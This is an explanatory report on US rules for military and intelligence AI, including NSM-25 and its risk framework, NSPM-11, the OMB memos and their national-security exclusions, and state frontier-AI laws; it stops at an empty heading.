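# US national-security AI rules and whether they can stand in for civilian regulation

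## What are the national-security AI rules, and what would it mean for them to replace regulation?

The United States has a separate set of rules for the AI that its armed forces and intelligence agencies use. Presidents set broad policy in memoranda. The Pentagon issues its own directives and memos, officials write conditions into contracts with AI companies, and Congress has put some limits and reporting requirements into law. Civilian AI rules mostly do not apply to these military and intelligence uses.

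The same companies' products are increasingly used on both sides of that boundary. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on its newest AI memorandum. Whether the internal rules can do the job that regulation does elsewhere is therefore a practical question, and much of the answer depends on procedural details, such as who signs a rule and what it takes to revoke it.

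Since 5 September 2025, the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name under an executive order (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Recent documents therefore use "Secretary of War" for the same office that older ones call "Secretary of Defense".

### What counts as a national security system

The boundary comes from a definition that Congress enacted in its current form in 2014, in a law on information security. Under the U.S. Code, at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), a national security system is an information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation runs on its behalf, and that meets one of two conditions. One is that the government protects the system at all times under its procedures for classified information. The other concerns the system's work, which must involve at least one of the following:

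- intelligence activities
- cryptologic activities related to national security
- command and control of military forces
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon
- a function critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions

The definition covers software that helps an intelligence agency sort intercepted messages and the target-recognition software in a missile. It doesn't cover an ordinary army payroll system or an application that manages routine personnel records, because the statute leaves out "routine administrative and business applications". That exclusion applies only to the last item in the list, so a personnel database that the government keeps permanently under classified procedures is still a national security system.

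The definition does not depend on the technology. If the same language model drafts letters for a civilian agency in one installation and summarises intelligence in another, only the second installation is a national security system. Agencies largely decide for themselves which of their systems qualify, using a checklist from NIST, the federal standards institute. The U.S. Code's *National security systems* section makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of the qualifying systems that the agency operates.

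### Six kinds of instrument

The rules come in six legal forms, ranging from acts of Congress, which are the hardest to undo, to clauses in a single contract, which are the easiest.

A statute is the hardest to change. Congress has to pass a new one and either get the president's signature or override a veto, which can take months or years and often never happens. The main vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law through which Congress sets defence policy. Some of its provisions concern the other instruments. For example, the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but leaves the Secretary free to make the change.

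Even a firm statutory requirement can leave officials some discretion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts, and Congress must authorize any new unified combatant command. But the project's leaders wrote in a 30 November memo that, if no legislation comes, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

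A regulation, in the strict sense, is a rule that an agency makes under power delegated by Congress. A valid regulation binds "all persons" and the courts just as a statute does, according to a 1987 appeals court ruling quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The agency must publish a proposal, take public comments (typically for at least 30 days), respond to them, publish the final rule and normally wait another 30 days before it takes effect. Repealing a rule generally requires the same steps, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), which cites the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*. Anyone injured by a rule can usually sue, and a judge can strike it down as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers.

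Military matters are largely exempt from this procedure. Agencies can skip public comment for rules on military and foreign affairs functions, their own management and personnel, and contracts, which together cover most of what a rule about military AI would address. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction in its rulebook for making rules, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which puts direction to the public or to other agencies in the Code of Federal Regulations and direction to the Pentagon's own components in internal documents.

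A president can issue or revoke a presidential memorandum with a signature. A memorandum stays in force when a new president takes office, but the new president can generally amend, repeal or replace it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains. President Biden signed NSM-25, the AI memorandum, on 24 October 2024, and it lasted a little over nineteen months. President Trump revoked it and the "associated guidance" in one sentence of its successor, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

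If a president issued a directive under a power granted by statute, Congress can revoke it, refuse to fund it or write its substance into law. If the president relied on constitutional authority, Congress may have no power to change it. Many national-security directives stay secret for years or decades, which makes it hard to know what they contain. In *Overlooked Orders*, Galvin (2024) reviewed the available directives and found that presidents have increasingly used them to shape domestic and economic policy.

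Departmental directives have a slower procedure than the presidential memoranda above them. With a narrow exception, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can sign one. The Department of War allots 160 workdays to issue or reissue a directive, 98 to change its substance and 51 to cancel it, not counting the drafting. These are planning figures, and officials can put an urgent document on a faster track. In NSPM-11, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 calendar days, or a little over 60 workdays, to update Directive 3000.09. Directives rank lower despite their slower procedure because a president can order changes to them. A new president can "immediately direct" agencies to withdraw discretionary directives from an earlier administration, according to a 2016 congressional analysis reproduced in FAS's *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*

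Memos in which a Secretary sets strategy or announces a policy rank below directives. They can establish Pentagon policy outside the issuance process, with no set coordination period, and a Secretary can change course by signing another memo. They are also harder for outsiders to see. The Pentagon posts the unclassified ones on a website, but only people with a department access card can open them there, and releasing one to the public requires a separate approval.

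The last kind of rule is the contract clause, which binds an agency and a vendor for as long as the contract runs. The two can amend it by agreement, and officials can change the terms for future purchases by memo. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) reported on one such memo, in which the Pentagon's contracting policy chief told acquisition leaders how to buy AI in line with President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The government can also end a contract, and NSPM-11 tells agency heads to do so, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring predicted that those policies would probably become contract requirements.

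This ranking is by durability, not legal force. A vendor can sue over a broken contract while it lasts, but NSPM-11's closing provisions disclaim any benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government or its officials, so the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue.

### Rules on use and rules on development

A use rule governs what an agency may do with an AI system. For example, the risk framework that accompanied NSM-25 forbade agencies to remove the human from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS.

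A development rule governs how a company or laboratory trains, tests, secures or releases a model, regardless of who later uses it. NSM-25 came closest to setting one when it told the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. This required the institute to seek the tests but left companies free to decline them.

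A rule can require testing before deployment without being a development rule. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to test the software of autonomous weapons, and senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before fielding. But these requirements apply only to weapons that the Pentagon itself intends to have. A model that makes it easier to break into computer networks is dangerous even if no agency buys it, and rules about what agencies may do do not reduce that danger.

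"Frontier model" here means a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. NSM-25 defined it in nearly the same way, as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. CSIS gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples, and contrasted them with the previous generation of AI systems, which tended to do one job, such as recognising faces. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though it is as capable as before, so a rule that applies only to frontier models stops covering older ones that may be no less dangerous. NSPM-11 tells agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available to national security staff, but its list of definitions omits the term.

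### Main events, 2012 to December 2026

- November 2012: Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issues Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems.
- January 2023: The Pentagon updates the directive.
- December 2023: The NDAA for fiscal year 2024 becomes law, with its duty to notify Congress of changes to the directive.
- 24 October 2024: President Biden signs NSM-25, and the White House publishes the risk framework the same day.
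- May 2026: The Pentagon announces its agreements with eight AI companies for classified networks.
- 5 June 2026: President Trump signs NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces NSM-25.
- July 2026: A Senate panel's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons makes news in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).
- October 2026: The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, reports on weak points in the Pentagon's oversight of its own AI.
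- 30 November 2026: A Pentagon memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations.

### Five tests for a substitute

An internal rule can replace a regulation without looking like one, but it must give people outside the agency roughly the same protection. Five tests help to judge whether it does: whom the rule binds, what it covers, who checks it, what happens after a breach, and how easily someone can withdraw it.

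Presidential orders differ from law in whom they bind. A regulator with authority from Congress can bind companies that sell nothing to the government. A president's memorandum binds the officials who answer to the president, and it reaches companies mainly through what they sell to the government. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes NSM-25 as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector.

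A rule can bind the right people and still not cover the risk. It may govern how AI is used but not how it is developed, or it may apply only to national security systems.

Internal reviewers have access to classified work that most outsiders lack, but they depend on the department they review for their authority and staff. As of February 2026, the Pentagon office charged with overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

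When an agency breaks the law on rulemaking, a court can compel the agency to act or can cancel what it did, but when a programme office departs from an internal guideline, its superiors decide what happens, and they may do nothing. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 GAO report which found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Waivers also belong under this test. A waiver formally excuses an agency or programme from a requirement, so conduct that would otherwise be a breach counts as compliance. For example, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon for "urgent military need".

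The case for internal rules is strongest on the test of how easily they can be withdrawn. AI changes faster than notice-and-comment rulemaking can follow, and officials can add an internal safeguard as quickly as they can drop one. NSPM-11 requires yearly reviews of Directive 3000.09 and of agency guidance to keep pace with the technology. But a company or citizen who relies on an internal safeguard has no guarantee of warning before officials withdraw it, and usually has no forum in which to object.

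## Why do civilian AI rules stop at national security systems?

Most of the rules for AI in civilian agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and supervises agency management. The three OMB memos below all exclude national security systems. The Biden administration issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 March 2024. On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, and issued a companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

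These civilian memos are also internal rules that bind agencies and not companies. M-24-10 and M-25-21 both include a footnote saying they create no rights or obligations for the public, and M-24-10 lasted barely a year. But two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the later Advancing American AI Act, direct OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. A president can therefore have OMB weaken the guidance but would need Congress to end the requirement to issue it.

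### The wording of the exclusions

M-24-10 excluded AI "being used as a component of a National Security System", and OMB kept the same wording in M-25-21. The exclusion depends on how an agency is using the AI at the time. M-25-22, which covers purchases, excludes AI "acquired for use" in such a system, so its exclusion depends on why the agency bought the AI. If the Army buys a model for office work and later builds it into a command system, the purchase falls under M-25-22 but the later use falls outside M-25-21.

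OMB explained in footnotes to its 2024 and 2025 memos on AI use that other policies govern national security systems. The 2024 footnote cited the forthcoming memorandum that became NSM-25, whose 2024 Framework was the national-security counterpart to M-24-10. The 2025 footnote omits NSM-25, although it was still in force, and refers agencies to a Pentagon strategy on responsible AI, a set of ethics principles for intelligence agencies, and Directive 3000.09.

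In another footnote, OMB specified in 2024 that AI was in scope when an agency used it to carry out "an enforcement or national security action". The 2025 version mentions only enforcement. This removes the words that expressly included national security work done on ordinary systems, but it doesn't exclude that work.

The exclusion for the Intelligence Community depends instead on who runs the AI. The Intelligence Community is a group of organisations listed in statute, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and intelligence offices inside several civilian departments. M-25-21 exempts these organisations from the safeguards for high-impact uses and from the inventory of AI uses, even on systems that have nothing to do with national security missions. For example, OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact, but an intelligence agency that screens job applicants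 with AI doesn't have to apply the safeguards, even if the tool is a routine administrative application. OMB only encourages it to. For its ordinary systems, the agency must still appoint a chief AI officer, publish a compliance plan and write a policy on generative AI. M-25-22 exempts the Intelligence Community from all of its requirements.

The statutory definition of "agency" that OMB uses also leaves out government-owned laboratories run by contractors, including those doing defence research, such as Los Alamos. M-25-21 may still cover some of their AI, because it extends to AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf.

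### What the exclusion removes

The strictest parts of M-25-21 concern high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. For these uses, OMB requires agencies to:

- test the AI before deployment against the results they expect in the real world, by querying it from outside if the vendor will not share the model or its code
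- write an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose, the quality of its data and its effects on privacy and civil rights, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI review it
- monitor the AI after deployment for failures and harm
- train the people who operate it
- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
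- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

An official has to sign the impact assessment to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

These rules have exceptions. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB has also not committed to penalizing agencies that don't comply. Commenters on the 2023 draft of M-24-10 asked it to make budget approvals depend on compliance, but it declined, noting that the relevant statutes and orders specified no such consequence.

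Outsiders learn about civilian uses of AI mainly from yearly inventories. For 2025, agencies had to send OMB a list of their AI uses by 22 December and post a public version by 28 January 2026. For each high-impact use in full operation, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires the agency to answer questions such as whether it tested the AI beforehand and whether people can appeal. Agencies may withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but they may not do so to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. The guidance repeats the exclusions in M-25-21, so agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system or used within the Intelligence Community.

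M-25-21 applies to military departments as it does to other agencies, so a high-impact AI use on an ordinary Pentagon system needs the full set of safeguards. But the Advancing American AI Act exempts the Pentagon from the inventory, and OMB lets it leave its most important current and planned uses out of the AI strategy it must publish. M-25-21 also lacks M-24-10's requirement that the Pentagon release yearly totals for its AI uses within the memo's scope, showing how many affected rights or safety and how far they complied.

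When the Pentagon waives a safeguard for an ordinary AI system outside the Intelligence Community, its chief AI officer must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the reasons. The public could therefore learn that the Pentagon had excused a system from a safeguard, but still have no list of the systems that are supposed to follow it.

### One model, three customers

Suppose a company sells the same language model to three government customers. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses it to help decide benefit claims, a Pentagon finance office uses it to calculate pay, and a military intelligence unit uses it to propose targets. The table shows how the OMB rules apply to each.

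| | Veterans' benefits | Pentagon payroll | Intelligence targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security system? | No | Normally no | Yes |
| M-25-21 safeguards for high-impact AI | Apply | Apply | Do not apply |
| Entry in the AI inventory | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Public summary of any waiver | Required | Required | Not required |
| Purchase under M-25-22 | Yes | Yes | No |

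The benefits case is the clearest because OMB lists decisions on federal benefit applications as presumed high-impact uses. If the department thinks its own use is an exception, it has to explain why in writing. A veteran whose claim fails partly because of the model's output should be able to get a human review.

The list also covers pay in federal employment, which clearly includes the Pentagon's civilian staff. Soldiers' pay might qualify only under the general definition of high-impact AI. For both groups, the safeguards apply only if the model's output is a principal basis for the decision, so they probably don't apply to a model that just answers questions about payslips. If the Pentagon kept the payroll system permanently under classified procedures, both memos would stop applying.

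Neither memo covers the targeting case. It is governed instead by NSPM-11, the department's own directives and the company's contract, along with Directive 3000.09 if the model is part of an autonomous weapon. If the unit belongs to the Intelligence Community, it is exempt on both grounds. Yet OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes attacks "in real world circumstances that could cause significant injury to humans". The exclusion removes the most obvious examples, the military's weapons and command systems. NSPM-11 has since ordered a governance policy for national security systems, meant to align with M-25-21.

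The purchasing rules protect the government as well as the public. M-25-22 requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train their commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. This government-wide rule covers the finance office, but the intelligence unit has to get the same protection from another policy or negotiate it.

### Laws that bind developers

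The OMB memos cover what agencies do with AI. A few laws bind the companies that develop it, so they could in principle apply to a model regardless of who buys it. None of the three laws discussed here excludes a developer just because it sells to the military, but all three make some allowance for national security.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the statute's text, shows no military exemption as such, so selling a model to the Pentagon does not exempt the developer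 from the law.

The first of three provisions that narrow the developer's duties is the definition of "catastrophic risk", which excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill. The developer's risk framework and assessments use that definition, so they can leave out what the armed forces lawfully do with the model. The law still requires a report when a developer or user loses control of a frontier model and someone dies, because that requirement doesn't refer to the definition of catastrophic risk.

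SB 53's contract clause could matter more. A duty under the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between the developer and a federal body. For instance, a secrecy clause covering a classified installation might override the duty to report an incident there but leave the company's other duties in place. The word "strictly" keeps the exception narrow, but a federal agency and its supplier can still agree to terms that override part of a state statute. Developers can also redact published documents to protect national security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the security concern allows.

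New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same exemption for lawful federal activity in its definition of catastrophic risk. It also defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so an agency that trained its own frontier model would not count as a developer. The New York State Senate text likewise permits redactions for national security. New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026) exempts academic research and Empire AI, a New York research consortium, but not federal contracts. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a large developer that fails to report one faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety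 and Education (RAISE)*. Only the state can enforce these duties, because the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

Congress could override both laws. The law firm Cooley noted in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws, but both laws stand until Congress or the courts act.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts military AI outright. Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a government or a company. A system sold to both armies and hospitals is still covered. The European exemption is therefore narrower than OMB's in one respect, because selling a system for civilian use keeps its provider under the law, whereas the American test is applied to each installation separately.

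### Reasons for the exclusion, and objections

OMB published its draft of M-24-10 for comment in November 2023 and received 208 submissions. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's reply to those comments, defends the exclusion of national security systems mostly on legal grounds. President Biden's executive order on AI had instructed OMB to leave these systems to a separate memorandum, and the Advancing American AI Act imposes no requirements on the Intelligence Community. OMB concluded that including national security systems would be "inappropriate" given the authorities it was acting under.

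That answer made sense in 2024, but OMB kept the exclusion in M-25-21 even after President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. OMB said only that other policies govern these systems.

OMB did not cite secrecy, probably the most obvious reason for exempting national security systems. Secrecy is a reason to limit public lists and appeals, since a list of targeting tools could help an adversary and someone under surveillance can't appeal a decision without learning of it. It is a much weaker reason to drop testing, impact assessments, monitoring or operator training, because cleared staff can do all of these inside a classified programme. Even public reporting can be partial, as the yearly totals in M-24-10 showed.

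Another possible reason is that the president commands the armed forces, and a commander should not lose a working system mid-operation because an assessment is out of date. But OMB answers to the same president, and M-25-21 already lets an official inside the agency grant waivers for critical operations. Concern about command seems a better reason for the Pentagon to write its own version of the safeguards than to have weaker ones. The EU's legislators made a related argument about who should regulate, saying that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force.

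Commenters on the American draft worried most about where the line between civilian and national security systems would fall. Some thought the definition of a national security system was so broad that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial security purpose, including tools for law enforcement or immigration. Others wanted OMB to explain how the rules apply when a system serves both civilian and security purposes, or when civilian and intelligence agencies share it. A few wanted no exceptions for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

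OMB replied that federal law limits which systems qualify, and that agencies do not make the designation lightly because it brings strict cybersecurity requirements. Those requirements probably do discourage some agencies from stretching the definition. But agencies still largely make the designation themselves, and cybersecurity is a different problem from the one M-24-10 addressed, since a well-secured system can still pick out the wrong person. OMB drew this distinction elsewhere in the same reply, when commenters asked it to merge the AI safeguards with the government's security approvals for cloud services. It explained that its guidance was mainly about how agencies use AI and how their decisions affect people, and less about general security controls. OMB left the exemptions unchanged for systems that serve both civilian and national security purposes, and gave no rule for deciding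 when such a system is exempt.

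## What did the 2024 memorandum and its risk framework require?

NSM-25 set rules for the systems that M-24-10 had left out about seven months earlier. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave the government three aims: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to work with allies on international rules.

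The Biden administration wanted agencies to adopt AI both faster and more carefully. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, warned that without quicker deployment the country risked "squandering our hard-earned lead", according to GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, Shaw (2025) counted more than 80 tasks that agencies were required to carry out, including work on visas for AI specialists, computing facilities and voluntary tests of frontier models.

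One part of NSM-25 required department heads to monitor and reduce nine kinds of risk from their agencies' own use of AI: physical harm, loss of privacy, discrimination, misuse by operators who don't understand a system, lack of transparency, lack of accountability, leaks of sensitive data, poor performance, and deliberate manipulation by adversaries. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the 2024 Framework) set out the detailed rules in four parts: restricted uses; minimum safeguards; inventories and oversight; and training and accountability.

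The Framework applied to AI in national security systems across the government, except in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff. Every federal use of AI, apart from some research and testing, was meant to fall under either M-24-10 or the Framework.

### Prohibited uses

The Framework banned nine uses of AI. Each ban applied only when an agency used AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing, and each had further wording that narrowed it.

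| Agencies could not use AI to | Narrowing words | What the ban left open |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their constitutional rights | "based solely on" | Tracking a protester who also had suspicious foreign contacts |
| Suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" | Any burden that the law permits |
| Disadvantage people for their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits | "unlawfully" | Any difference in treatment that the law permits |
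| Detect or infer a person's emotions | "except for a lawful and justified reason" | Health support for consenting staff, and other reasons that an agency could justify |
| Infer traits such as religion or political identity from biometrics | "relying solely on" | The same inference from a face scan combined with a name or address |
| Estimate civilian casualties before a strike | without "rigorous testing" and trained oversight | Estimates from tested software under trained staff |
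| Decide a person's immigration status | "final determination" | A recommendation that an official then approves |
| Issue intelligence reports based only on AI output | "without sufficient warnings" | The same report with a clear label |
| Remove the human from decisions on using nuclear weapons | actions "critical" to the president's decision | Automation of less important steps |

The word "solely" left the largest gap, because the ban did not apply to an agency that had any other genuine reason to track someone. The Framework did not specify how strong that reason had to be. The two bans that depended on "unlawfully" covered only what the law already forbade. They could still be useful inside an agency, because an official can report and stop a breach of policy without waiting for a court ruling.

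The rules on casualty estimates and AI-only intelligence reports were in effect conditions of use, since an agency that met them could go ahead. The nuclear rule was the closest to an absolute ban.

The list of prohibitions was in one respect firmer than its wording suggests, because the Framework let officials waive safeguards but not prohibitions. Department heads could add prohibitions and had to publish any that weren't classified. The administration could remove a prohibition only through the Deputies Committee, a group of second-ranking officials from the national security departments.

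### High-impact uses

A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks. The risks included harm to people's safety, privacy and rights, as in the civilian rules, but also harm to national security, democratic values and international norms.

Agencies had to check every current and planned use against this definition. To make that easier, the Framework presumed that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or "significantly influences" the outcome of any of these activities:

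- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect the person's safety, liberty, job or immigration status
- determining a person's immigration classification, including asylum
- any activity on M-24-10's own list of sensitive uses, if it took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned entry to the country
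- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that might unintentionally be weaponizable
- running malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, where the code could spread by itself, behave in unintended ways or damage critical infrastructure
- producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

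The entries on weaponizable materials and malicious code covered some of the dangers that worry people about frontier models. But they applied only to agencies' own work and did not forbid it. An agency could deploy self-spreading code that an AI rewrote as it went, provided it followed the safeguards first.

The list gave less protection to foreigners abroad, because it included M-24-10's sensitive uses only where they had a link to the United States. It also did not name the selection of military targets, so software that proposed buildings to strike overseas was high-impact only if the agency decided it met the general definition, whereas software that classified a person as a threat would be on the list. The Framework deferred to Directive 3000.09 on AI inside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

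A separate category covered AI that affected soldiers, civilian employees and people with job offers, for instance in hiring, promotion, dismissal or medical diagnosis. Its threshold was lower, since the output only had to be a "significant basis" for the decision.

### Minimum safeguards

By 22 April 2025, 180 days after the Framework came out, agencies had to begin following minimum practices before using high-impact AI, including systems they already had.

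The agency first had to complete a risk and impact assessment. In it, the agency had to explain what the AI was for, what benefit it expected and why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to document how the system might fail and compare the expected benefit with the risks that remained after any precautions. If a vendor would not share its training data, the agency had to obtain enough information to judge where the data came from and whether they matched the inputs the system would receive in use.

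The agency then had to test the system in a realistic context to confirm that it worked as intended and that the precautions were good enough. The Framework encouraged agencies to finish testing with a pilot or limited release.

Agencies then had to obtain an independent evaluation of the system, but only "to the extent practicable". The reviewer could not have been directly involved in developing the system, but could work for the same agency. The Framework suggested the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for its use of AI, as one possible reviewer. The same officer chaired the AI Governance Board that received the evaluation, unless they designated someone else, and could waive the evaluation requirement.

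Agencies also had to look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, for example by checking whether a model was less accurate for some demographic groups. Operators needed training in how the system they used worked and how it was likely to fail. Agencies had to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and make clear which humans were accountable for decisions based on AI. Staff needed a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses.

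Once a system was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring and testing it, give the results to its operators, and have people periodically review whether the risks or the need for the system had changed. Senior leaders had to approve uses with significant risks and uses that could damage the country's reputation or foreign policy.

The Framework used "shall" or "must" for most steps, but if testing failed, or if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, it stated only that the agency "should not use" the AI. An agency that completed every step and got bad results could therefore argue that the Framework allowed it to continue. Under M-25-21, by contrast, civilian agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

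The Framework offered something like M-25-21's human review and appeal, but only to federal personnel, not to members of the public. An employee who lost access to classified information partly because of an AI system's output was supposed to learn that AI had played a part, if law and policy allowed, and to have a way to dispute the decision where practicable.

### Waivers, inventories and public reports

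A Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific application after consulting the agency's privacy and civil liberties officers or other relevant officials. At the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and AI Officer held this power, as a Department of Defense directive designates that officer as the department's Chief AI Officer.

The officer had to give written reasons based on a risk assessment of the specific system. The three permitted grounds were that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. M-25-21 has close equivalents of the first two.

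A waiver lasted up to a year, but the officer could renew it any number of times. The officer had to make the decision personally, keep a central record of waivers, and reassess a waiver if the system's circumstances changed significantly. The officer also had to report each waiver to agency leaders immediately, and to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Someone outside the department therefore had to be told sooner than under the civilian rules, which give agencies 30 days to tell OMB.

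The public would learn much less about waivers. Departments had to publish a yearly total of their waivers and the number still active. Civil liberties officers had to include the scope and justification of each waiver in their existing annual reports, as far as protecting intelligence sources and methods allowed. A civilian waiver, by contrast, comes with a public summary of the reasons.

Agencies also had to compile a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses, including those under waivers. Each entry had to describe the use, its benefits and risks, and how the agency was managing those risks. The inventory went to the national security adviser, and the Framework did not require a public version. On the civilian side, the Justice Department listed 315 AI entries for 2025 while withholding some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI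 Applications*.

The Chief AI Officer had to enforce the safeguards and also promote the use of AI, including by removing barriers to responsible use and advocating for AI within the agency and to the public. Privacy and civil liberties officers provided a partial counterweight. They reported directly to the head of the agency or the principal deputy, could receive anonymous complaints, and had to report at least once a year on their oversight of AI. The agency was to publish these reports as far as secrecy allowed.

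The final part of the Framework required agencies to standardize training and decide who would assess risks, how staff would report misuse, and how to hold developers, operators and users accountable. It set no penalties. Agencies also had to update their whistleblower protections so that staff could raise concerns about harm to safety, privacy or civil liberties.

### An example: flagging suspected threats

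Suppose that in 2025 an intelligence agency wanted software to search travel and financial records and flag people entering the United States as suspected security threats. Because this would be an intelligence activity, the software would be part of a national security system, and the Framework would apply.

The agency would first check the prohibited uses. It could not design the software to flag people solely for attending protests, or let the software make the final decision to refuse someone entry. If the software counted protests alongside unexplained payments, the ban on tracking people "solely" for protected activity would no longer apply. The ban on unlawfully burdening free speech might still apply, and the agency's lawyers would have to settle that question before the agency went further.

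Next, the agency would check whether the use was high-impact. It clearly would be, because classifying people as security threats is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and a flag could affect someone's liberty or ability to enter the country.

The risk assessment would have to account for how rare real threats are. Say the agency screens a million travellers, of whom 100 are real threats, and the software is right 99% of the time about both groups. It would flag 99 threats and 9,999 innocent people, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. The Framework set no minimum accuracy, so the agency would have to judge whether this was good enough.

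A realistic test would use a similar mix of people. If half the people in the test were threats, about 99% of the flags would be correct and the software would look far better than it was. An official who had not helped develop the software would then evaluate it, if practicable.

The agency would also have to check the software for bias. If it held no data on travellers' religion, it could not tell whether the software made more mistakes about people of one religion, and collecting that data would create a privacy risk. The Chief AI Officer could waive that part of the bias check for up to a year on this ground, and would have three days to report the waiver to the national security adviser.

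With so many false flags, the agency would have little justification for putting people on a watchlist automatically. It could reasonably reject that design and approve a narrower one, in which a flag only sends a traveller's file to a trained analyst, who must find other evidence before anyone acts on the flag. The agency would add the system to its inventory and track how many flags the analysts confirmed.

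Outsiders would see very little of this. The published total of waivers would rise by one, and the Framework would give the travellers no right to know that software had flagged them. The agency could have made a worse decision at almost every step without anyone outside the executive branch finding out.

### What agencies did before June 2026

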